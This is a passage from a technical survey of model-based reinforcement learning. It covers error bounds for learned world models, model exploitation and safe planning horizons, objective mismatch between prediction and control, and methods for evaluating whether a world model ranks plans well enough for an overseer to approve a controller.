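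Part of the looseness comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument lets the model misplace a fresh 1 percent of all the probability at every step, which comes to 200 percent after 200 steps. They track the overlap between the real and the predicted distributions instead. At least 99 percent of the overlap survives each step, so after 200 steps the two still share at least 13 percent. If the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, the resulting bound is

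1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

where δ is the total variation error, half the L1 error. Model error thus acts like extra discounting, as if at every step the run might drop, with probability δ, into a state that pays nothing. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

| L1 error of 0.02 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible return | 10 | 100 |
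| Simulation lemma as above | 2 | 200 |
| Sharper classic form, γ·L1/(2(1 − γ)²) | 0.9 | 99 |
| Lobel and Parr's bound | 0.83 | 49.7 |

Lobel and Parr construct a pair of environments that reaches the bound exactly, so no formula that uses only these quantities can give a tighter bound. Their δ is a worst case that has to hold in every state, whereas D is an average over the states the policy visits. The policy that is best in the model can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the bound, since the model may overvalue the first and undervalue the second. At γ = 0.99, that allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100.

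The average covers situations that the new policy will meet, but the test recordings usually come from an older policy. Luo and colleagues give a version of the lemma that measures the model's error on the recordings and adds a term for the difference between the two policies. This term can be large even when the policies are similar. Suppose the old policy chose evenly between two actions and the new one picks one of them 57 percent of the time. With γ = 0.9 and a perfect model, the added term is about 28, although no return can exceed 10. Keeping the new policy very close to the old one would shrink the term, but as Wei and colleagues note, the purpose of learning is usually to improve on the old policy quickly.

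### Whether the training loss is to blame

Jiang argues that theory does not support model-based learning's reputation for compounding errors much more severely than model-free learning. Almost every method that learns from single transitions, including many model-free ones, accumulates error at least linearly with the horizon. When the task is to find a good policy rather than just evaluate one, error often grows quadratically with the horizon in popular model-free methods, but only linearly in the model-based one.

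*Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that the amount of data needed to learn a good policy hardly depends on the horizon when rewards are scaled so that the total for any trajectory lies between 0 and 1. The method is ordinary. It fits a model by maximum likelihood, keeps every model that fits the data nearly as well, and plans with the most pessimistic of them if the dataset is fixed, or the most optimistic if the learner can collect more data. The guarantee requires that the true dynamics be among the candidate models and stay the same at every step. If the dataset is fixed, it must also cover what a good policy would do.

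Jiang proposes that long rollouts go wrong in practice because engineers minimise a different one-step error from the one in the lemma. The lemma requires a small L1 error between probability distributions, which maximum likelihood training achieves given enough data and a model class that contains the true dynamics. In deep reinforcement learning, however, engineers commonly train a model to output a single next state, minimising the squared distance between that state and the recorded one.

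A small squared distance does not imply a small L1 error. Suppose the cup will certainly be at 30.0 centimetres and the model predicts 30.1. The model gives probability 1 to the wrong state and 0 to the right one, so the L1 error is 2, its maximum. It would be the same if the model had predicted that the cup would be on the floor. Asadi and colleagues make this point with an environment that randomly adds or subtracts one constant and a model that uses a slightly different constant. Total variation is 1 however close the constants are, whereas the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move, equals the difference between them. Jiang also cites Talvitie's video-game models, which produced images that the game never shows, whereas a model with a small total variation error would produce real images most of the time.

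Squared error is still justified when the model's value function is smooth, meaning that nearby states have similar predicted returns. Let C be the most that V̂ can change per unit of distance. If the world is deterministic too, the exact formula above gives

error in predicted return ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × C × average distance between predicted and true next state

The size of C depends on the dynamics. For the policy that is best in the model, Asadi and colleagues' results give C ≤ k/(1 − γL), where k is the most the reward can change per unit of distance and L is the model's Lipschitz constant, provided γL is below 1. Suppose the reward changes by at most 0.01 per centimetre, the average prediction is 0.2 centimetres off, and L = 1. At γ = 0.9 the bound is 0.18 out of 10. At γ = 0.99 it is 19.8 out of 100, which is weak but still informative, unlike the 200 above. If L is 1.1, the bound at γ =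 0.9 rises to 1.8, and at γ = 0.99 it no longer holds because γL exceeds 1.

Linear control problems with a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise meet the smoothness condition, at least where the state stays within limits. In these problems, minimizing squared error is also equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation. In other problems, whether the condition holds depends on the reward. Asadi and colleagues generated 100,000 small random environments, each with a random model. When the reward followed the numbering of the states, so that neighbouring states had similar values, Wasserstein error closely tracked the error in predicted value. When rewards were random, it had no advantage over the other measures.

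Smoothness tends to fail where an overseer most needs it. Near the edge of the table, a half-centimetre difference in the cup's position determines whether it stays standing or falls and breaks, so C is very large there and a small average distance guarantees very little.

Jiang's argument vindicates the model-based approach in principle, but most of the practical concerns remain. Engineers still use squared error, so their rollouts still fail in the way he describes. The bound still grows linearly, so it guarantees nothing at long horizons. The data must still cover the situations that the new policy will bring about. The argument also concerns only the return, so a model could easily satisfy the lemma while an overseer sees wrong predicted states that happen to earn the right reward.

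The smoothness condition applies to the value function in the model, so an engineer can examine it by shifting a state slightly, rerunning the rollout and seeing how much the predicted return changes. The lemma also holds when the average is taken over the states that the policy visits in the model, so the engineer can check before deployment whether the recordings include those states. Jiang thinks researchers have paid too little attention to properties of the learned model.

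### When a model reverses a ranking

A planner needs to rank plans in the right order, but it doesn't need to predict their returns accurately. If two plans have true returns of 10 and 8, predictions of 4 and 2 still lead it to choose the better plan. Predictions of 9.1 and 9.2 would be much more accurate, but the planner would choose the worse plan because they reverse the order.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, builds its definition of model exploitation on such reversals. Take a reward function and a set of policies, and write J for a policy's true expected return and Ĵ for the one the model predicts. The model is exploitable if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

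J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

A planner that moves from π to π′ gains predicted reward and loses real reward.

According to the main theorem, a model is exploitable on any policy set large enough to contain an open region, which means some policy together with every slight adjustment of its action probabilities. The only exceptions are models that rank every pair of policies exactly as reality does and models that give all policies the same return. The theorem does not cover tasks in which all policies really do earn the same return.

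The proof compares the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises the true return fastest at a given policy with the direction that raises the predicted return fastest. If the two differ, a small step in some third direction raises one return and lowers the other, which produces a reversed pair. A region can therefore be free of reversed pairs only if the two directions coincide everywhere in it. Because each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, coinciding throughout even a small region forces the two returns to rank all policies the same way, which is the first exception.

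The theorem still applies if we consider only the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one, or only the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

The theorem proves only that the model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The proof finds that pair among policies that differ by a tiny step, so the loss may be tiny too, and the paper accepts that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. But the theorem does mean that an overseer cannot have a certificate that a learned model, trained in the usual way and slightly wrong somewhere, never misranks two policies.

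Choosing from a short list of controllers is different, because a finite list contains no open region. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has a negative result about finite sets, but it is less discouraging than it sounds. The result compares exploitation with reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on a flawed reward function and badly on the intended one. Earlier work had shown that, under mild conditions, a finite set of policies always allows a flawed reward function that ranks the policies somewhat differently but never reverses a pair. The paper shows by counterexample that this guarantee does not hold for models. In the counterexample, one policy earns the full reward at every step, another earns nothing, and a third falls in between, whatever the dynamics. The guarantee fails there only because every possible model ranks the three policies correctly.

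Lobel and Parr's bound can be applied directly to a short list of controllers. If the model's predicted returns for two controllers differ by more than twice the bound, the one with the higher predicted return also has the higher true return. With a total variation error of at most 0.01, a predicted difference above 1.65 is enough at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 the difference would have to exceed 99.5 out of a possible 100.

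### The safe horizon

Since small reversals are unavoidable, the paper introduces a tolerance τ and counts a reversal only if both gaps exceed it: reality prefers π by more than τ, and the model prefers π′ by more than τ. Adding the two gaps shows that the model's errors on the two policies must then total more than 2τ. Each error is at most Lobel and Parr's bound, so if that bound is no larger than τ, such a reversal cannot happen. Setting the bound equal to τ and solving for the effective horizon gives the safe horizon:

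1/(1 − γ) ≤ [(1 + τ) + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/δ)] / 2

For a total variation error of δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of τ = 1, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to δ = 0.0001, makes the horizon about nine times as long, at (2 + √40000)/2 = 101 steps. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(τ/δ), which gives 10 and 100 steps for the same two errors.

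That exchange looks better if the tolerance is a share of the largest possible return. The same formula then gives a horizon that grows almost in proportion to the model's accuracy:

| Worst-case error δ | Safe horizon, τ = 1 | Square-root rule, τ = 1 | Safe horizon, τ = 10% of largest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 32 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 100 | 1,112 |

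A two-state example shows that the bound is tight. One state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other is a dead end that gives none. In reality, one action is safe and the other leads to the dead end with probability δ, but the model swaps the two actions. Both gaps then equal the bound exactly. A model would rarely be wrong about exactly what determines the best action, but a bound that depends only on δ has to cover that case.

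Less contrived models produce smaller reversals than the bound allows. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the bound with the actual reversals in a three-state problem at γ = 0.9. A computer search through random models found two that reverse rankings. For one, the bound was 8.79 and the largest actual reversal was 0.66. For the other, the bound was 8.52 and the largest reversal was 4.35. A third model, a blurred copy of the true dynamics, reversed no rankings, though the bound was 5.58. All three models were very inaccurate, with δ between 0.14 and 0.81, so we can infer little from them about how loose the bound is for a well-trained model.

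### Using the limits for sign-off

An overseer cannot simply measure δ, look up the horizon and approve the controller, because δ is the largest error over every state and action, which Luo and colleagues describe as hard to achieve or assess in practice. A held-out test gives an average over recorded situations. To be 95 percent sure that an outcome the model rules out has a real probability below 1 percent, an engineer would have to try the same action in the same state about 300 times without seeing that outcome. For 0.01 percent, it takes about 30,000 trials, and each further state needs its own trials. For Dreamer's effective horizon of about 333 steps, a tolerance of 1 would require δ to be about 0.000009.

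The theorem also covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, which excludes the cup on the table. The formula is not useful there, because a deterministic model of continuous positions has δ = 1 if it is even slightly wrong. The safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is then two steps, however small the error. A version for robots would probably have to replace total variation with a distance such as Wasserstein and add a smoothness condition. The paper leaves continuous problems to future work.

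The horizon here is the effective horizon set by the discount factor, not the number of steps in a rollout. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, about 35 percent of the total discount weight still falls on rewards after step 11, so a planner that stops at 11 steps optimizes a different objective.

Shortening the planner's horizon can itself reduce the return, which the safe-horizon theorem leaves out. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the discount factor that defines the task from the one the planner uses. It bounds the lost return by the sum of two parts. The first comes from model error and grows with the planner's horizon. The second comes from short-sightedness and, for rewards between 0 and 1, equals the task's effective horizon minus the planner's. If the task has a horizon of 100 steps and the planner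 is held to a safe 11, the second part alone allows a loss of 89 out of 100. The safe horizon protects the ranking of policies only for the shortened task, in which later harm counts for little, although an overseer may care about it a great deal.

Their experiments show that a short horizon can nonetheless be the better choice. They generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and a true discount factor of 0.99, and estimated models from 5 to 50 short recordings. On average, the planner did best with a discount factor below about 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps, and the best discount factor rose with more data. Longer horizons can do worse because the planner overfits. When only the next reward counts, the rewards alone determine the best policy. As the horizon grows, more policies could be best under some dynamics, so the planner has more chances to pick one that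 only suits the errors in the estimated model.

One way to choose the horizon is by testing. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, fit a model to two of them, and use it to plan with each candidate discount factor. They then score each resulting policy in a second model, fitted to the remaining part, using the true discount factor. Across different amounts of data, this method performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor. It doesn't require knowing the model's worst-case error, but both models come from the same recordings, so the test also omits any hazard that never occurred in them.

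When the real system or a good simulator is available, the planning horizon can be tested more directly by running the planner at different horizons and comparing the returns. *HaM-World* (2026) changed only the planner's horizon, without retraining the models. On all four tasks, the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 8.8 to 85.8 percent lower than at the original setting, even though planning took at least three times as long.

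When control fails at long range, the cause may be the planning objective rather than the model's predictions. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a planner whose success rate fell from 94 percent to 26 percent when the goal moved from 25 steps away to 100. With the same model but a learned measure of how reachable the goal is as the objective, the planner succeeded 98 percent of the time at both distances. On another trained model, the learned measure gave only 34 percent success, while a simple distance between decoded positions gave 70 percent, because that model's predictions had drifted too far from real states for the learned measure to work. An engineer who sees control fail at long range should therefore vary the objective as well as the horizon before deciding how far the model can be trusted.

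## Checking whether better predictions give better control

Suppose a planner is choosing among three plans for carrying the cup, and each plan has a penalty that combines delay and spillage. One learned model overestimates every penalty by 5, while another estimates all three closely.

| | True cost | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2.0 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Plan B | 2.3 | 7.3 | 2.1 |
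| Plan C | 4.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 |

The second model's mean squared error is about 0.03, against 25 for the first. But a planner that uses the first model picks plan A, the best plan, while one that uses the second picks plan B. An overseer might still prefer the second model. If the overseer rejects any plan with a predicted cost above 5, using the first model means rejecting all three plans, although none has a true cost above 4.

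### Two separate optimisation problems

The name for this gap comes from Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that the method alternates between two optimisation problems:

training: find the θ that maximises Σ log p_θ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

control: find the actions aₜ, …, aₜ₊T that maximise the expected value of Σ r(sᵢ, aᵢ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, and p_θ is the probability the model gives to the next state s′ after action a in state s. The first sum, called the log-likelihood, runs over all recorded steps and is higher when the model gave more probability to what happened. The second sum adds up the rewards r along a rollout of the trained model. The first problem doesn't include rewards, and solving the second doesn't change θ. Objective mismatch means that a better solution to the first problem need not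 lead to a better solution to the second.

A perfect model would close the gap between prediction and control. Lambert and colleagues trace the standard approach to system identification, a branch of engineering that assumes practically unlimited data covering every state and action. Under those conditions, it makes sense to fit the data well everywhere and use the model for any task. A learning robot has far less data, so its model will be wrong somewhere, and the likelihood gives no extra weight to errors that would spoil the task.

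### The 2020 experiments

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of cart-pole, a simulated pole balancing on a cart, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. They used each model for planning in ten trials and compared the average reward with the model's log-likelihood on three kinds of data. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives these correlations:

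| Data used to measure the likelihood | Cart-pole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of an expert controller | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Recordings of the learning controller | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole range of states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

For cart-pole, the correlation disappears as the data cover more of the state space. Half-cheetah doesn't follow this pattern. Its results on expert data fall into two clusters, which the researchers link to an early failure in some trials that the robot could not recover from. In both tasks, a good likelihood score on broad data is a weak indicator of good control. Calculating the likelihood on continuous stretches of a recording instead of shuffled single steps strengthened the correlation slightly.

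A second experiment followed cart-pole models through training. The planner's reward rose and then fell, while the validation loss, the error on data held back from training, was still slowly improving after 500 passes through the data. An engineer who kept the model with the lowest validation loss would therefore have kept a worse controller. But before the reward fell, the models' error had already begun to rise on recordings of the learning controller, so in this simple task, testing on those recordings could have shown when to stop training.

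The third experiment started from a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. The researchers searched for small changes to the last layer of the network, about 1 percent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The changes they found cut the reward to 98, measured over five trials, and slightly improved the likelihood. Because the researchers searched for such a model on purpose, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. It does rule out approving a controller just because its model's likelihood is above a set value.

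Lambert and colleagues call their work an initial exploration, and they followed training in detail only for cart-pole. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, later saw the same mismatch in a simulated moon landing. They trained a Dreamer-style world model on 872 landings flown by people, saved it at 100 points during training, and had a planner fly 20 landings with each saved version. In one run, the smoothed return peaked at 153 after 310 passes through the data and collapsed after 380, although the validation loss kept improving. Other runs with the same data and settings never collapsed.

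They then looked for a warning sign that could be found without test flights. They calculated 108 summary measures from the models and the recorded flights, but none predicted the collapse reliably. The best candidate failed on new training runs. Earlier versions of their paper claimed that a measure they had devised could pick good saved versions of a model without test flights, but they withdrew that claim. On this evidence, someone choosing among saved versions has to test them by flying some landings.

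### Realistic video and useful video

Many newer world models predict video, and their developers often judge them by how realistic the video looks. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey this literature and argue that it has run into objective mismatch again without using the tools that earlier researchers developed for it. They arrange the evidence for a model on a ladder, from visual plausibility at the bottom to whether a policy optimised with the model performs better in reality at the top. They object that papers often support claims high on the ladder with evidence from lower down.

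*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much realism helps. An agent proposes several plans, a video model generates the future each would lead to, and the agent carries out the most promising plan before starting again. In one task, a simulated robot moves around a building to identify an object partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle. A vision-language model working alone succeeded in 50.3 percent of 551 episodes. Adding Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters that produces attractive clips from text prompts, raised this to 58.3 percent. Training Wan2.1 further on recordings of actions and the views that followed them raised it to 62.6 percent.

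SVD, a generator with 1.5 billion parameters, reached a success rate of 61.0 percent after the same kind of training, higher than the much larger Wan2.1 without it. Across the models, success rose with controllability, meaning how closely the generated views matched the views that the action actually produced. High image quality scores did not guarantee success. Runway Gen4, a commercial generator, fits this account less well because it had the highest success rate, 64.8 percent, without any of the extra training.

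Controllability in this sense is itself a measure of prediction accuracy. *World-in-World* is therefore evidence against judging a model by its realism, but it does not show whether accuracy is a good guide to control.

The gains were much smaller where a robot arm had to handle objects. The best video model raised success from 44.5 to 46.5 percent, or four more successes in 200 episodes. With a weaker starting policy, success rose much more, from 24.0 to 44.7 percent, so part of the benefit depends on how much room the policy has to improve. Zhang and colleagues think contact and arm motion are harder to predict than a change of viewpoint. An overseer of the cup-carrying arm should expect the same difficulty, so a convincing predicted clip of a grasp is weak evidence that the grasp will hold.

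### Which errors change the choice

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, studied why equally accurate models can lead to different decisions. They built a small world in which they could choose which parts of the state a model got wrong. An agent on an 8-by-8 grid has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The state consists of twelve numbers, six relevant to the task (such as the positions of the agent and the key) and six irrelevant (such as a colour and the positions of drifting objects). Two models had total errors within 1 percent of each other. The agent reached the goal in 97 percent of episodes with the model that had errors only in the irrelevant numbers, and in 37 percent with the model that had errors mostly in the relevant ones.

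Across 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was only −0.25, while for error in the numbers relevant to the task it was −0.84. But the relevant numbers change with the task. When the colour determined which of two goals was safe, the success rate of a model that was often wrong about the colour fell from 97 to 82 percent, because it sometimes sent the agent into the hazard. Approval of a model for one task therefore doesn't carry over to another, even if the model and the world stay the same.

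These correlations come mostly from models with artificial noise. Among the seven models that Wang and colleagues trained from data, error in the relevant numbers did not predict success. The model with the lowest such error succeeded 4 percent of the time. Its training had ignored the irrelevant numbers, so its rollouts soon contained states unlike anything in the data. Another model was trained on random movements, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. Its average errors were small, but at the moment of pickup it predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key" when the true value was 1. Every plan that went through the door therefore looked hopeless, and the agent never reached the goal. For the robot arm, this means measuring error at the moment the gripper closes on the cup as well as on average.

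This approach also requires someone to know which variables matter, which is difficult when the state is a list of unnamed latent numbers. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, divide the error in a way that needs no such knowledge. They start a simulator from the same state many times and carry out a different plan each time. Let zⱼ be the latent state that plan j really leads to, pⱼ the predicted one, and z̄ and p̄ the averages over all plans. Then

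average of ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + average of ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

The first term on the right is the shared error, which is the same for every plan. The second is the action-specific error, which is the model's error in predicting how one plan's outcome differs from those of other plans.

An error shared by every plan's predicted states can change which plan the planner picks, even though adding 5 to every cost in the opening example did not affect the choice. Suppose the goal is at position 0, the cost is the squared distance from it, and two plans end at 1 and −2, with costs of 1 and 4. A model that shifts every prediction by 2 puts the endpoints at 3 and 0, with costs of 9 and 0, so the planner picks the wrong plan. The damage from a shared error depends not only on its size but also on how closely its direction matches the difference between the candidates' predicted outcomes.

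Min and colleagues compared shared error with action-specific error in four families of model on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, moving between two rooms, reaching with an arm, and moving a cube. For each task they took 256 starting states and 300 plans per state. They used the true outcomes to correct one kind of error at a time, then checked how well the corrected model ranked the plans. Shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In 6 of those 14, however, correcting the action-specific error gave a better ranking and a better set of top plans than correcting the shared error. The other 10 of the 16 combinations were inconclusive on at least one of the comparisons, and none clearly favoured correcting the shared error.

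Developers may sometimes do better to correct the shared error than the action-specific error. In a separate experiment with another model, LeWorldModel, where the robot carried out the average of the best-ranked plans, correcting the shared error worked better on block-pushing and reaching. How much of the error is action-specific also depends on which plans are compared. With four plans per start, sampled differently, the action-specific part was larger in 15 of 16 cases.

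The same analysis reveals a side effect of training with squared error. Let g be the size of the predicted differences between plans relative to the true differences, and c the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if the predicted differences point in exactly the right direction. The action-specific error, relative to the true differences, is

1 + g² − 2gc

which is smallest when g = c (for c above 0). If c is 0.3, a model that gets the size right scores 1.4, and a model that shrinks the differences to 0.3 of their true size scores 0.91. Squared error thus rewards a model for understating how much the choice of plan matters. On block-pushing, Min and colleagues found that further training with squared error reduced g from 0.71 to 0.25 at a horizon of 100 environment steps, with no clear improvement in direction. An overseer who compares forecasts of two plans from such a model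 will see futures that look much more alike than the real ones would be.

### The decision-relevant residual

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, apply the idea directly to costs. A planner that picks the lowest cost makes the same choice if you add the same amount to every predicted cost or multiply them all by the same positive number. So the researchers look for the a > 0 and b that bring a·(predicted cost) + b as close as possible to the true costs. The remaining error is the decision-relevant residual.

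They prove that the chosen plan's cost, measured as distance from the goal in latent space, exceeds the best plan's by at most twice the largest remaining error. In the opening example, subtracting 5 removes all of the first model's error. For the second model, the best choice of a and b leaves a largest error of 0.195, so the chosen plan can cost at most 0.39 more than the best plan. It actually costs 0.3 more. In their experiments they use an averaged version of the remaining error, which equals √(1 − ρ²) when ρ, the correlation between predicted and true costs, is positive. It is 0 for the first model and 0.19 for the second. The guarantee carries over to the task only if distance in latent space is a good measure of success.

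The researchers trained six released combinations of model and task further in three ways each, for a total of 18 configurations. Prediction error fell in all of them. The researchers then measured how much the extra training reduced the avoidable loss, which is how much worse the original model's chosen plans were than those it would have chosen using the true outcomes. The effect ranged from a 57 percent reduction to a 17 percent increase, though the worst results were within the noise.

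Prediction error fell by 23 percent in one configuration on block-pushing and in another on the cube task. On block-pushing, the residual fell by 19 percent and the training removed 57 percent of the avoidable loss. On the cube task, the residual fell by 3 percent and the training removed 8 percent of the avoidable loss, which is indistinguishable from zero. Over all 18 configurations, the improvement in selection had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the reduction in the residual and 0.61 with the reduction in prediction error.

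The difference between 0.82 and 0.61 is less conclusive than it looks. The 18 configurations come from only six starting points, so they are not 18 independent tests. Lu and colleagues had also committed, before looking at the test data, to a simpler measure, how often the model puts two plans in the right order, and that reached 0.73. Since 0.61 is far from zero, an engineer who has only the prediction error still has some useful information.

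### Testing with a fixed set of plans

In an ordinary trial, a different model makes the planner consider different plans and brings the robot into different states. If success goes up, nobody can tell whether the model chose better or merely searched elsewhere. The recent studies avoid this by giving every model the same plans, and their methods combine into one procedure:

1. Choose starting states that a simulator can restore exactly, including some in which a mistake would be dangerous.
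2. Run the planner once from each state and freeze its last batch of candidate plans, between 64 and 300 of them in these studies.
3. Carry out every plan in the simulator and record how well it does by the task's own measure of success. For an overseer, also record any harm.
4. Let each model score the frozen plans, and compare its ranking with the true one.
5. Score the plans again from their actual outcomes, with the planner's usual cost, to find out whether that cost is itself a good measure.

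For step 4, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, use a measure that is easy to read:

(true cost of the chosen plan − true cost of the best) / (average true cost − true cost of the best)

The score is 0 if the model picks the best plan and 1 if it does no better on average than a random pick. Over many episodes, the numerators and denominators are summed separately before dividing. The second model in the opening example gets 0.3/0.77, or 0.39.

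The plans should include those the planner ends up with, because they are the hardest to rank. On a maze task and on block-pushing, Zhang and Li got values of about 0.6 for the planner's last batch and 0.3 to 0.4 for its first. By the last batch, the search has thrown out every plan that is easy to identify as bad using the model. Recorded data can hide this weakness. *What Should World Models Plan Over?* (2026) compares two systems with almost the same error on recorded block-pushing, 2.81 and 2.89. For one of them, HWM-Macro, this error differed greatly from the error on the actions its planner selected, and the other system succeeded more often overall.

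The test also shows that a controller's success rate can hide weaknesses in how its model ranks plans. In the maze task, with a small search, the last batch contained a successful plan in 90.3 percent of episodes, but the top-ranked plan succeeded in only 56.2 percent. With the much larger search that the model's developers use, the top-ranked plan succeeded in 75.7 percent of episodes, and a plan drawn at random from the last batch succeeded in 76.9 percent, so the model's final ranking added nothing to what the search had already achieved. When the controller replanned after each action, it succeeded about 90 percent of the time with either search.

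With the larger search, the planner succeeded in 77.1 percent of episodes when it carried out a single plan to the end, and in 91.0 percent when it replanned. An overseer who approves one plan for the whole movement can expect only the lower success rate. To get the higher rate, they have to let the controller depart from the approved plan or approve each new plan as it comes.

The procedure needs a simulator, since a real robot can't return to exactly the same state 300 times. If the simulator has the wrong friction between gripper and cup, the "true" ranking is wrong too. The test measures only how well the model ranks the plans, so if the model is used for a veto, the engineer still has to report plain prediction error on the variables that describe harm.

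### When the goal measure is at fault

Image-based planners usually score a plan by the latent distance between its predicted outcome and an image of the goal. Step 5 of the procedure shows when that distance predicts success poorly.

Min and colleagues ran such a check on LeWorldModel by measuring the rank correlation between the planner's cost and the real distance from the goal. On the reaching task, replacing the predicted outcomes with the actual ones raised the correlation from 0.464 to 0.975, so almost all of the ranking error came from the predictions. On block-pushing, the correlation rose from 0.193 to 0.631, so a good part of the error came from the cost. On the cube task, the correlation was near zero either way, both for LeWorldModel and for the other four families of model, so better dynamics would not improve the ranking.

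Lu and colleagues blame the goal measure less. They counted a bad choice as a failure of the measure if the planner would still have chosen badly given the true outcomes. Such failures occurred in at most 20 percent of states for every original model and task, including the cube task, while prediction failures occurred in 28 to 94 percent. The two studies used different starting states, and one evaluated the single plan that the planner picks, while the other evaluated the ranking of all 300 plans and the quality of the best 30. A measure could rank most plans badly and still put a good one first, which might explain the disagreement, but neither study tests this.

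A faulty measure can steer a planner away from its goal, which is worse than adding noise. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, which described the planner that improved so much with a different objective, explains what was wrong with the original one. In the paper's two-room world, the latent distance stopped growing when the agent was about 80 units from the goal and shrank beyond about 120 units, so the planner could lower its cost by moving away. Of 37 failed attempts at distant goals, 26 ended farther from the goal than they had started. The latent state did contain the agent's position, which a simple linear formula could recover almost perfectly. An overseer who saw only the planner's falling cost would have thought that the agent was getting closer.

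Prediction error measured in latent space can also be misleading. When researchers removed the part of LeWorldModel's training that keeps different situations apart, its prediction error fell by a factor of about ten thousand, but its success rate fell on every task. The encoder had collapsed, giving different situations nearly the same latent state, which is easy to predict. Errors measured in the latent spaces of two encoders are therefore not comparable, and a sudden large drop in error is a reason to check the encoder.

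### From better rankings to better control

There is little evidence so far that using these measures as training targets improves control, or that a model with a better ranking controls better. Min and colleagues trained LeWorldModel's predictor with six different objectives on four tasks, three times each, for a total of 72 runs. Some objectives reduced the action-specific error. On the reaching task, one reduced it by 8.4 percent compared with ordinary training, but the planner's success rate changed by −2.3 points (uncertainty range −8.1 to +3.5). None of the special objectives produced a confirmed gain in success over ordinary training with the same budget. On block-pushing, that ordinary further training lowered the planner's success rate by 6.6 points.

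Lu and colleagues had slightly better results. Further training raised the success rate in 9 of the 13 configurations they tested with replanning, and the clearest gain was 3 points on a task with a wall. On block-pushing with DINO-WM, training removed 57 percent of the avoidable loss, but the success rate went from 91 to 90 percent, a change well within the noise. Their own remedy, which scores each plan by the consensus of several separately trained models, raised the success rate by an average of half a point across nine preregistered comparisons. Zhang and Li trained two new scoring functions that ranked fixed plans better than the original cost function did, but neither raised the success rate.

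Replanning probably explains much of why ranking actions better improved control so little in these experiments. A controller that replans after each action can correct a mediocre choice before it does any harm, so a better ranking adds little. Most of the tasks are also short, and the planners already succeed at many of them around 90 percent of the time. Better ranking may help more than these experiments suggest when an action can't be undone, such as spilling a cup, but nobody has shown this yet.

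Even when control improves along with prediction, better prediction may not be the cause. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tests this in agents built from language models, which developers sometimes train to predict the results of their own actions. The experimenters trained some agents on mismatched results, so the agents learned to predict the wrong things. These agents predicted much worse but kept a substantial part of the improvement in their tasks, so some of the benefit must have come from the additional training itself. A developer who says that a more accurate model made a controller safer should be able to show what happened when the same amount of training used mismatched results.

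## Choosing between predicting the world and predicting what matters for the decision

A developer can train a model directly to support good decisions, instead of training it to predict accurately and then checking how well it ranks plans. Wei and colleagues call such methods decision-aware. They reviewed 46 papers and sorted the methods into four groups: distribution correction, control as inference, value equivalence and differentiable planning. The choice of training goal matters to an overseer because a model that only has to support good decisions does not have to predict anything a person can recognise.

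### What likelihood training offers and what it costs

Standard training maximises the log-likelihood, which for a model M̂ is the average of log M̂(s′ | s, a) over the recorded steps. When the observations are images, developers often use reconstruction, which trains the model to reproduce the next image. Because neither objective involves reward, the model can forecast events that the reward ignores. Suppose the cup-carrying robot earns reward only for placing the cup. A model trained by likelihood still has to learn how a person's hand moves across the table, so an overseer worried about the hand can look for it in the rollout.

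Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, object that models built to reconstruct images use most of their capacity on detail that may be irrelevant. If a model is too small for its data, this can leave too little capacity for what matters to the decision.

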